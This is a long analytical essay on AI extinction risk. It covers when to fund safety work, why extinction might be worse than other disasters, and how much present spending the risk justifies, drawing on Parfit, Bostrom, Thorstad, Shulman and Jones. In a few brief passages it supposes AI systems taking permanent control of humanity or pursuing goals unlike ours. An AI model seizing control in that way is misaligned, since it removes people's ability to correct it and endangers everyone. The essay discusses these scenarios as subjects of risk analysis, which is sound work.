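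People can agree that a risk is urgent without agreeing on when the harm might occur, because a modest chance of early harm can be reason enough to start work now. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the researchers disagreed about timelines.

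### Why early dangers can deserve extra work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked how to divide safety work between the case where advanced AI arrives within 20 years and the case where it arrives in 20 to 70 years. At the time, almost everyone thought the later case was much more likely. But if AI came later, many more people would have worked on its safety by the time it arrived, so one more year of work would add less.

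He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and that the chance of solving it therefore rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. One extra unit of work then raises the chance in proportion to 1/x, where x is all the work people will have done before they need a solution. In his simpler model, the value of work on the early case relative to the later one is a product of three ratios:

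(chance of early case ÷ chance of later case) × (relevance of today's work to early case ÷ relevance to later case) × (total work on later case ÷ total work on early case)

A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product of the medians is 3.3, so by these estimates work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though that case seemed much less likely.

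This model assumes that today's work does not attract any later work. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which making a field 1% bigger today keeps it 1% bigger permanently. That gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, where 3 is the median estimate of how much more work people had already done on the later case. Work on the later case is then about one and a half times as valuable. He thought reality was somewhere between the two models and concluded only that we may be underinvesting in early scenarios.

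His early period ended in 2035, and the Metaculus forecasters now assign more than half of their probability to dates before then. If we raise the first ratio from 0.22 to 1 and leave the others alone, work on the early case comes out ahead in both models, by factors of 15 and 3. But the other ratios date from 2015, and the field has changed so much since then that these numbers are at most a rough guide.

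The argument favours waiting if the danger is centuries away, because later generations will probably know what the dangerous systems look like and people will have had far more time to work on them. Some work is still worth doing early. Ord's study of how timing affects the value of work gives the examples of choosing a direction for the field, improving one's own abilities and helping the field to grow. Someone worried about the year 2700 should probably train researchers before trying to design a safety mechanism for a machine nobody can yet describe.

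But if AI speeds up its own development, dangerous technology that we would otherwise expect in the 26th century could arrive in this one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether, in the next few years, AI might progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%.

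### What a longer window adds

Lengthening the window can never lower the probability, because every future in which AI kills everyone within 100 years is also one in which it does so within 1,000. A longer window therefore makes it easier to satisfy the contributor's premise that the chance isn't vanishingly low, without any new evidence about AI. A constant risk of 0.1% per decade amounts to about 10% over a thousand years, but the second figure sounds far more alarming.

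Total extinction risk becomes an almost useless measure over very long periods. A constant hazard of 1.05% per century leaves a 90% chance of surviving a thousand years, but the chance of surviving a million years is 0.9^1000, or roughly 10⁻⁴⁶. Anyone who thinks humanity might last that long must expect the hazard to fall at some point.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes a related objection to cumulative figures, which is that a small change in them can require an enormous change in the risk per century. For example, to raise its chance of surviving the next billion years by one in 100 million, humanity would have to keep its total risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Ord's estimate of existential risk in the present century is about one in six.

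Thorstad also argues that people alive now can do something about the risk in their own century and perhaps nearby ones, but much less about the risk a thousand centuries from now. His examples involve far longer periods than the contributor's, but the point also applies to a thousand years. If the risk is spread evenly across the centuries, about nine-tenths of it comes after the first, when other people will be making most of the decisions.

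A 1,000-year window makes it easier to exclude remote chains of causes than a much longer one would. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone* notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, though the commenter thought the real risk to humans over the next ten years was much lower than the mammal record suggests. If humans faced a natural extinction risk of one in a million per year, they would have a 0.1% chance of dying out that way within 1,000 years and a 63% chance within a million. At that rate, natural extinction would hardly matter over 1,000 years, but over a million years humans would probably die out for some reason anyway, and it would be hard to say what difference AI had made.

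A deadline is still a poor way to exclude remote causes. Suppose an AI system helps a politician narrowly win an election in 2040, and in 2900 two states whose borders trace back to his policies destroy each other and everyone else. This extinction would fall within the 1,000-year window, despite AI's remote role in it. But the window would exclude a case in which an AI took power in 2040 and deliberately killed the last humans in 3100, although AI would clearly be the cause.

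A longer window also worsens the attribution problem that Johnston raised. By 2800, AI may be as much a part of ordinary life as electricity is now, and almost any war, famine or epidemic would then involve it in some way. A rule about causes would exclude the butterfly whatever the deadline. It could require, for example, that the extinction result from what an AI system did or from what people used it to do.

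Short windows can also make mere delay look like prevention. A policy that moved a 10% chance of extinction from 2035 to 2038 would look like a complete success over ten years but achieve nothing over a thousand. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) therefore treats total existential risk as the cumulative probability over time when it asks whether a later arrival of superintelligence would be safer. Over a long window, the three extra years reduce the risk only if researchers use them to make the systems safer.

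### Can a distant extinction need action now?

Waiting centuries to act on a late risk assumes that each generation can deal with the danger when it comes, but some decisions may leave later generations without that choice.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems take permanent control by 2060. Suppose also that, if they do, they keep people alive for 500 years, and then there is a 50% chance that one of their projects makes the Earth uninhabitable. The chance of extinction is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, and all of it comes after year 500, as with the late risk. But people can reduce it only before 2060. If they halve the chance of losing control, the chance of extinction falls to 5%, as it did in the early case. The urgency depends on when people lose the ability to prevent extinction, which may be long before anyone dies.

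Hutchinson uses the term "lock-in" for events that predictably affect the very long run. She thinks it is extremely hard for anything we do now to have such effects, but regards extinction as a clear exception because its effects last indefinitely. Loss of control would be another exception if it were permanent.

But five hundred years is a long time for any arrangement to last. If people had a 10% chance of regaining control in each century, they would have about a 41% chance of regaining it within five centuries (1 − 0.9^5). Early prevention would still be valuable, but the generations in between would also substantially affect the outcome. Someone who wants to act now has to say which present decision would be irreversible. Otherwise the same argument would make every distant danger urgent, including many we have no idea how to influence.

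Uncertainty about dates does not justify waiting until the decision is obvious. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) calls it a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. If there is a fair chance that people will lose control of AI by 2060, they have to prepare before they know whether it will happen. A forecaster could make this clear by giving both the probability that AI causes extinction within 1,000 years and the probability that, within the next 50 years, people lose their last chance to prevent it.

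## Why would extinction be worse than other disasters, and for whom?

Whenever extinction happened, it would be a disaster for the people alive at the time. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within the lifetimes of the 8 billion people now living, the expected number of deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) is

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

If the 1% is instead spread evenly over 1,000 years, the chance of extinction in the next 50 years is about 0.05%, which means about 4 million expected deaths in that period. Even this smaller figure is a reason for concern for someone who doesn't share the contributor's hope for a big, utopian future.

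But expected deaths alone don't distinguish extinction from other disasters. A 10% chance of a pandemic that kills 800 million people also amounts to 80 million expected deaths. And Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The key difference seems to be that if humanity survives, other people will outlive them.

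Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views on how bad extinction would be into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views. Someone with an equivalence view thinks extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about, so a painless and voluntary end might not be bad at all. Someone with a further-loss view thinks the end of humanity is a loss in addition to the deaths. A pro-extinctionist thinks it would be better if humanity did not continue, though the way it ended could still be terrible.

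### The argument from future lives

The best-known argument for a further loss comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is plainly the best of these and killing everyone the worst, but Parfit asked whether the bigger gap is between peace and the 99% war or between the two wars. He expected most people to choose the first gap. If we count only deaths, they are right. With today's population, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and killing the survivors would add 80 million.

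Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because survivors could rebuild. Civilisation is only about 5,000 years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so extinction could cut off nearly all of civilisation's potential history.

Parfit noted that two very different groups could agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret that humanity never reached its highest achievements in these areas.

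Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, put numbers on the loss. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. He concluded that reducing existential risk should dominate our decisions whenever we act from impersonal concern for humankind. His rule for such decisions, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He called it a rule of thumb because there are other moral ends.

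Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the broader claim that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They define the far future as starting roughly a century after a decision, so it covers about nine-tenths of the contributor's 1,000-year window. They compare work on the far future with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000. They don't consider that near-term benefit small, but argue that the far-future benefits available to us are many times larger.

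Their estimates of the number of future lives range from 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds settle the Milky Way. The probability-weighted average depends mostly on the largest possibilities. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10³² lives to that average, while a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it.

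These figures depend on humanity surviving every other danger. If those dangers carried a constant 1% risk of extinction per century, humanity could expect to last about 100 centuries. At 10 billion lives per century, preventing extinction now would save about 10¹² future lives. That is a ten-thousandth of Bostrom's figure but still more than 100 times the present population. This correction leaves Parfit's judgement intact but weakens the case for spending heavily on tiny reductions in risk.

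The argument from future lives also implies that the date of extinction within the next 1,000 years barely affects how bad it would be. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, dying out in 2900 instead of 2050 would preserve less than a millionth of that time. But the date matters a great deal to someone who cares only about people alive today.

### Can it be bad for people who never exist?

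On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for people who exist or will exist anyway. If humanity dies out in 2050, the people who would have lived in 2200 never exist, so there is nobody for whom their absence is worse. Similarly, a couple who decide not to have children do not harm the children they might have had. On this view, the loss of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives does not make extinction worse, however large the true number is.

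Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if we could not justify it to each person it affects. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise people psychologically. Only the last two count for a contractualist, so whether extinction is wrong depends on how it happens. Every victim would have a complaint if a machine killed everyone, but it is hard to see who could complain if people freely chose to have no children and lived out their lives contentedly.

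An extinction in 2900 is a harder case. On a person-affecting view, its victims can still count even though they do not exist yet. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills or injures thousands. We can assume that the same people would have been born if he had checked it, so his laziness was worse for them. An engineer who ignores a hidden fault in a long-lived AI system could harm the people of 2900 in the same way.

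Most decisions about AI would affect who is born. A law that delayed advanced AI by ten years would change where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive their children. A child conceived a month later would be a different child. After several centuries, probably nobody alive would have existed without the law. Governments might instead reject the law, and AI might kill everyone in 2900 as a result. If the victims had good lives until then, rejecting the law was not worse for them, because they would never have been born if it had passed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

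Parfit concluded that we cannot explain what is wrong with such choices by pointing to the people they harm, and that we need a principle about the quality and quantity of the lives people live, whoever those people are. He admitted he had not found a satisfactory one. McMahan, discussing the same problem for climate change, thinks no sane person doubts that we have moral reasons not to cause disasters a century from now. Most people would presumably say the same of the deaths in 2900. It seems too narrow to hold that those deaths give us no reason to choose differently today.

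But someone can reject the appeal to unlived lives without going that far. She could compare how well the people alive in 2900 would fare under each policy, whoever they turn out to be. By this measure, a policy under which they all die young is worse than one under which a different set of people live to old age. She would still give no weight to the centuries after 2900 in which nobody would be alive.

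If the world's population stays at 8 billion and the 1% chance of extinction is spread evenly over the 1,000 years, about 76 million of the 80 million expected deaths come more than 50 years from now. Most of the victims would be people whose identities depend on what we do before then.

### Valuing humanity itself

People may want humanity to continue without wanting as many happy lives as possible. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts maximising the number of happy lives with a different reason for survival: humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. Similarly, someone who values a cathedral wants to preserve it, but needn't want to build as many cathedrals as possible.

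This lets us say that extinction is a further loss even if we accept the intuition of neutrality, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. One problem with that intuition is John Broome's "greediness objection", which Frick discusses. It concerns policies that harm existing people but also add happy ones. If adding people is neutral, such a policy can count as neither better nor worse than doing nothing, which means a supposedly neutral addition has offset a real harm.

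Final value explains why a war that kills everyone would be much worse than one that kills 99%. But it doesn't support Bostrom's arithmetic, because if humanity is valuable in the way a cathedral is, a population ten times as large need not be ten times as valuable. On this view, it is also unclear how much sacrifice preserving humanity would justify.

Samuel Scheffler, whom Mogensen also cites, considers how you would react if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but that the Earth would be destroyed 30 days after your death. He expected many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, to seem much less worthwhile. If he is right, the prospect of extinction can be bad even for people who die before it happens, because much of what they do relies on others coming after them. The argument is stronger for extinction soon than for extinction in 2900, since few of today's projects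 need nine centuries to produce results.

Handfield, another philosopher, thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He argues that impartial reasons will probably come to favour ending it, so our descendants would face a conflict between the two kinds of reasons. Since humanity will not last forever, some generation will have to face the loss of its projects. Preventing extinction this century passes that loss from us to a later generation.

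### Is survival clearly good?

Bostrom's sums assume that people's lives usually have significant positive value. If future lives are bad on average, a larger future is worse. Take a forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance of a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

If she lowers the chance of the good future to 45%, the expected value becomes −10. On these numbers, a modest change of opinion about politics or technology is enough to make losing the future count as a gain. Parfit thought it was not irrational to have high hopes, at least for progress in ethics, but a hope supports the argument from future lives much less than a forecast would. Anyone who relies on that argument has to defend this optimism as well as their estimate of the future's size.

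People with suffering-focused views think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and some think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Coleman and colleagues note that some ethical theories count extinction as bad only insofar as it causes widespread suffering. For someone who accepts such a theory, the largest estimates of how many lives the future could hold are alarming, because if one in a million of 10⁴⁵ digital lives were miserable, there would be 10³⁹ miserable lives.

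Extinction by AI is still unattractive on this view, because killing 8 billion people would probably cause a great deal of suffering, and the systems responsible might go on to cause more. But someone who holds it may prefer to work on preventing the worst futures in which humanity or AI survives, which makes reducing suffering a rival priority to preventing extinction.

In three surveys by Coleman and colleagues, two in the United States and one in China, 66% to 70% of participants said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 6% to 10% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Participants' strongest reasons for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. This suggests they cared about more than the deaths, though the researchers had supplied the list of reasons.

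### Could AI successors carry on what matters?

Unlike an asteroid, an AI that caused human extinction might leave other minds behind. Like Ord, Bostrom does not limit "humanity" to our species, because he sees no reason to think that the species boundary marks out what we have reason to value. Greaves and MacAskill likewise use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours.

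The largest estimates are hard to apply to extinction by AI because the 10⁴⁵ lives are digital. If digital minds can have lives that count, AI systems that replaced us might live many of them, so we can't simply add all those lives to the loss.

How much of value would survive depends on what the successors were like. Bostrom warned that a new intelligent species evolving after us might lack the qualities we have reason to value, because intelligence is necessary for a good future but not sufficient. The same applies to machines. An AI that felt nothing and covered the planet with paperclips would preserve nothing of value, while one that had experiences might be happy or miserable. The usual argument that AI could cause extinction also starts from systems whose goals differ from ours, so we have less reason to hope for good successors in that case than if people set out to create them.

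The answer is no clearer if humanity itself is what matters. Finneron-Burns doubts that most people, when pressed, think humanity is simply all living humans. She suggests that they treat it almost as a corporate entity independent of its parts. A university, for example, can outlive all its founding members. But if intruders killed all the staff and students and used the buildings for something else, few of us would say the university had survived.

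Being replaced by good successors also would not compensate the people who died. The 80 million expected deaths would still count, and on a person-affecting view they are most of what makes extinction bad.

### When do lay people judge extinction uniquely bad?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction about ordinary opinion. They asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

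The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the question and repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
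| Catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long, utopian future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues attribute the results to participants focusing on the victims and neglecting the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility versions, which weaken the focus on victims, raised the share in Britain. In America, the effect of the sterility version was not statistically significant. The reminder about the long term raised the share in both countries.

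The utopian version had the largest effect, but it both promised a long future without war, crime or sadness and mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. People who judged extinction uniquely bad might have been thinking of lost happiness or of lost culture, so the result does not favour Bostrom's reason over Frick's. It still suggests that the contributor was right to tie the badness of extinction to hopes for a utopian future. In a separate American sample, people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

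The percentages also leave out everyone who did not rank the outcomes in the expected order. In the plain British version, 50 of the 213 people who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad, which is 19% of all 257 who saw the question. The excluded share was larger among Oxford students, at about a third of those who saw the plain version. Among students who gave the expected ranking, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 77% in the utopian one.

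The researchers also recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, mostly through effective altruist and related channels. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking in the plain version, 24 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad. The sample is tiny and selected for concern about the subject, so we cannot infer from it whether the belief leads people to the cause or the reverse. But the gap between 86% and roughly 20% is wide enough to suggest that outsiders could accept the movement's estimate of the probability of extinction and still think much less is at stake.

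Schubert and colleagues suspect that more reflection would bring lay people closer to Parfit's view, because participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But this correlation doesn't show that reflection caused their view, and someone can think carefully about future generations and still agree with Finneron-Burns that people who never exist have no complaint.

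## How much is it worth spending now to lower the risk?

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that a reduction in the risk of extinction isn't necessarily worth a huge amount, even if extinction would deprive humanity of its whole future, as Parfit thought. He argues that people who think the risk is high have the least reason to value a reduction so highly, because those who survive this century's dangers still have to survive the next century's, and the higher the later risks are, the less future there is to save.

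His simplest model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that the risk of extinction is r in every century, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. Let V be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces another future that is also worth V:

V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r

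Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v + V, which equals v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If r is 20%, surviving the century is worth 5v, and halving the risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so the gain is 0.1 × 5v = 0.5v. If r is 2%, survival is worth 50v, but halving the risk raises the chance of it by only one percentage point, so the gain is again 0.5v. Cutting the risk by a fixed amount is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of one percentage point gains 0.5v when the risk is 2% but 0.05v when it is 20%.

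Half a century of human existence is still a great deal, equal to 5 billion lives at 10 billion per century. But in this model, reducing this century's risk by one part in a trillion is worth only a hundredth of a life. That is too little to support the argument from future lives, which was supposed to show that even minuscule reductions outweigh almost everything else.

More generous assumptions raise the gain less than one might expect. *High risk, low reward* also covers a future in which value grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. Halving this century's 20% risk then gains 2.5v. If value stayed constant but people could somehow halve the risk in every century, the gain would be 5v.

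### If the risk later falls

The result changes completely if humanity is living through a time of perils, in which the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if people get through it. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that. Surviving this century is then worth about 1,000v, and halving this century's risk gains

0.1 × 1,000v = 100v

That is 200 times the gain under a constant risk, but nearly all of it comes from the very distant future. If we count value over only ten centuries, including this one, survival is worth just under 10v and the gain under the time of perils is about 1v. That is only slightly more than twice the 0.45v gain under a constant 20% risk.

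The contributor's 1,000 years is the window in which extinction might occur. We choose separately how many years of lost value to count, so we can't use the window to choose among these figures. If extinction happened in 2050, within the contributor's window, the loss could still include everything people would have done in the year 50,000. Someone could also worry only about extinction in the next 50 years and count a billion years of lost value.

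The length of the dangerous period matters too. If the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to s, the gain from cutting this century's risk by f is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is at most v, so only the second can make the gain astronomical. The table shows the gain this formula gives for halving a 20% risk, with value counted over the whole future.

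| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 century | 10v | 100v | 1,000v |
| 2 centuries | 8v | 80v | 800v |
| 5 centuries | 4.4v | 41v | 410v |
| 10 centuries | 1.8v | 14v | 135v |
| 20 centuries | 0.6v | 1.9v | 15v |
| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long, happy life is likely to follow, it makes sense to put a lot of effort into surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

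### Would safe AI make the future safe?

Pessimists usually think the risk is high because technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves. Future technology will be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs some reason to think people will quickly get better at managing dangerous technology.

Carl Sagan, the astronomer behind the idea of a time of perils, hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a large fall in risk. In a more united world, for example, countries would care about everyone's safety and not just their own. But even if a country with only 5% of the world's people united with all the rest, it would be acting for just 20 times as many people, while the risk in the example falls by a factor of 200, from 20% to 0.1%.

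The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that societies should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption adds less to people's lives and they have more to lose. Under some conditions, this spending drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to consumption, while pessimists mainly fear new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, even though each country would prefer to let others pay.

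Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk this century at one in 10,000, out of a total risk of one in six. It seems unlikely that a few colonists on Mars could stop a hostile AI that controlled Earth.

Thorstad set AI itself aside as too large a subject for his paper. In a 2022 comment quoted on the EA Forum's page about the time of perils, Carl Shulman expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. His reasons include that AI systems with the right goals would block threats from those with the wrong ones, and that automated police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. On this view, making AI safe would remove both the danger from AI and the other dangers that would otherwise cut the future short, which is why some proponents do not want people to do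 without advanced AI.

*Charting the precipice*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, breaks a strong version of this argument into 18 premises, including that safe AI would be capable enough to deal with every other existential risk and that the resulting future would be good. The premises could fail in many ways, for example if AI made people richer without making them safer, or sped up the invention of other dangerous technologies. Rethink Priorities considers it reasonable to give the full set of premises a low probability, possibly below 1%, though it adds that some of them may be unnecessary. The permanence Shulman describes is also a danger, because a police force that nobody could remove for billions of years would preserve its makers' mistakes for just as long.

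A low probability doesn't make the time of perils irrelevant. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and that otherwise it stays at 20%. Halving this century's risk then gains

0.01 × 100v + 0.99 × 0.5v ≈ 1.5v

At 10%, the gain is about 10v. So for someone who counts value over the whole future, most of the expected gain can come from the chance that the risk falls, even if they think it probably will not.

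### Discounting the distant future

Economists usually give less weight to future benefits than to present ones. At an annual discount rate of d, a benefit t years from now counts for 1/(1 + d)^t of its full value. Over a thousand years, a small difference in d changes that fraction enormously.

| Annual discount rate | Weight left after 1,000 years |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 1% | 0.005% |
| 3% | 1.5 parts in 10 trillion |

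At a discount rate of 3% a year, the deaths of all 8 billion people in a thousand years would count for about a thousandth of one death today. Even at 1%, it hardly matters whether the risk falls after a "time of perils". At that rate, halving this century's risk gains 0.16v if the risk later falls to 0.1%, and 0.14v if it stays at 20%, where v is the value of one century.

Some people discount future benefits merely because they come later, which is called pure time preference. Many philosophers reject it, since a death in the year 3000 is no less bad for the person who dies. Economists who include it in their discount rates can reply that most people are impatient and that a government should respect its citizens' preferences. But that reply is weaker when most of the people affected haven't been born and can't say what they prefer.

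Another reason to discount future benefits is opportunity cost. A dollar that earns 3% a year will be worth more later, so a project such as a bridge should do better than the investment it displaces. But over a thousand years, that dollar would have to grow to nearly $7 trillion. No known investment can be relied on to do that, and no sum of money could bring people back after extinction. Opportunity cost helps us decide when to spend, but it doesn't show that later lives are worth less.

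Uncertainty is a less controversial reason to discount future benefits. A benefit that may never arrive, because humanity may be extinct by then, is worth less than a certain one. A 20% risk of extinction per century reduces expected future value in the same way as a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. Thorstad suggests that opponents of longtermism could rely on this instead of pure time preference. But discounting for the risk of extinction counts it twice if the model already includes it, as his does.

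### Counting only people alive today

These disputes matter much less if the benefits to people alive today justify the spending, as Shulman and Thornley argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024). They think democratic governments can't base policy on the argument from future lives, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They rely instead on the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

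Their argument concerns global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to derive a combined risk of about 17% over the next century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They propose measures, including better vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety research, that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

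A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a population of 9 billion. If Americans are as likely to die as anyone else, each American's risk falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, and

0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 lives

American agencies value safety measures by how much people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. Shulman and Thornley use a deliberately low figure of $7 million per life saved, which puts the total benefit at $1.27 trillion. Even if all of it comes after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion. They calculate that about 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test without counting foreigners or future generations.

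The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is a judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about estimating AI risk apply fully to it. The result is also of little use for judging AI spending alone, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. On the same assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about one in 65,000.

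It is also easier for spending to pass a government's test than to be the best use of a donor's money. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. Bednets save a life for around $4,000. To match them, the $10 billion for AI would have to lower the risk by about 0.05 percentage points. That isn't obviously out of reach, but it is over 30 times the reduction that the government's test requires. A finance minister and a donor could therefore accept the same estimates and reasonably make different decisions.

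In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers only AI. If a life is worth $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he accepts that this may not have been the right amount.

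His model then asks how much of GDP to spend each year before a single moment of danger. In the baseline case:

- The danger comes after ten years, and the chance of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, he calculates that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Giving future people as much weight as one extra generation the size of today's raised the 15.8% baseline to 29.5%.

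The 15.8% in the March 2025 version of the paper is hard to reconcile with these inputs. Paying 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. It would lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to count ten years of payments as only one. If we count the full cost, spending 1% of one year's GDP costs $850 per person and reduces risk by an amount worth about $345. Further spending removes even less risk per dollar, so the best amount in the baseline case would be nothing. The simulations use the same equation, so the 8.1% average has the same problem.

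That doesn't refute Jones's broader point, because the answer depends heavily on the inputs. With a 5% risk, the same $850 would buy a reduction worth about $1,700. Shulman and Thornley also assume that a dollar removes about 20 times as much risk as it does in Jones's baseline, although the risk they consider includes pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford, that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

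Counting only present people can also favour taking risks. In earlier work, Jones asked what one-time chance of killing everyone people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. For people who get little from extra consumption once they are rich, the answer was 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even they should accept a risk of about 25%, because it makes little difference to them whether they die of cancer or of AI. By this reasoning, research that makes AI safer is worthwhile for people alive today, but many of them could die during a long delay. Someone who also cares about later generations would accept far less risk, because those generations could still get the cures if AI came a few decades later, but would never exist if humanity went extinct.

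### Do the effects last, and can anyone predict them?

A donor who hopes to benefit the distant future also has to make a difference that lasts. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on reducing existential risk. He estimates that the health programme yields about 10,000 years of healthy life. For the spending on existential risk, he counts only benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now.

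Those benefits fade because later events can cancel them. Suppose a grant prevents extinction in 2050, but a war kills everyone in the year 5000. The grant makes no difference after the war. Its effects would also end if another intelligent species evolved on an Earth without humans and built a civilisation, since there would then be a civilisation with or without the grant. If events like these together have a constant chance of one in 1,000 per year, the difference lasts 1,000 years on average.

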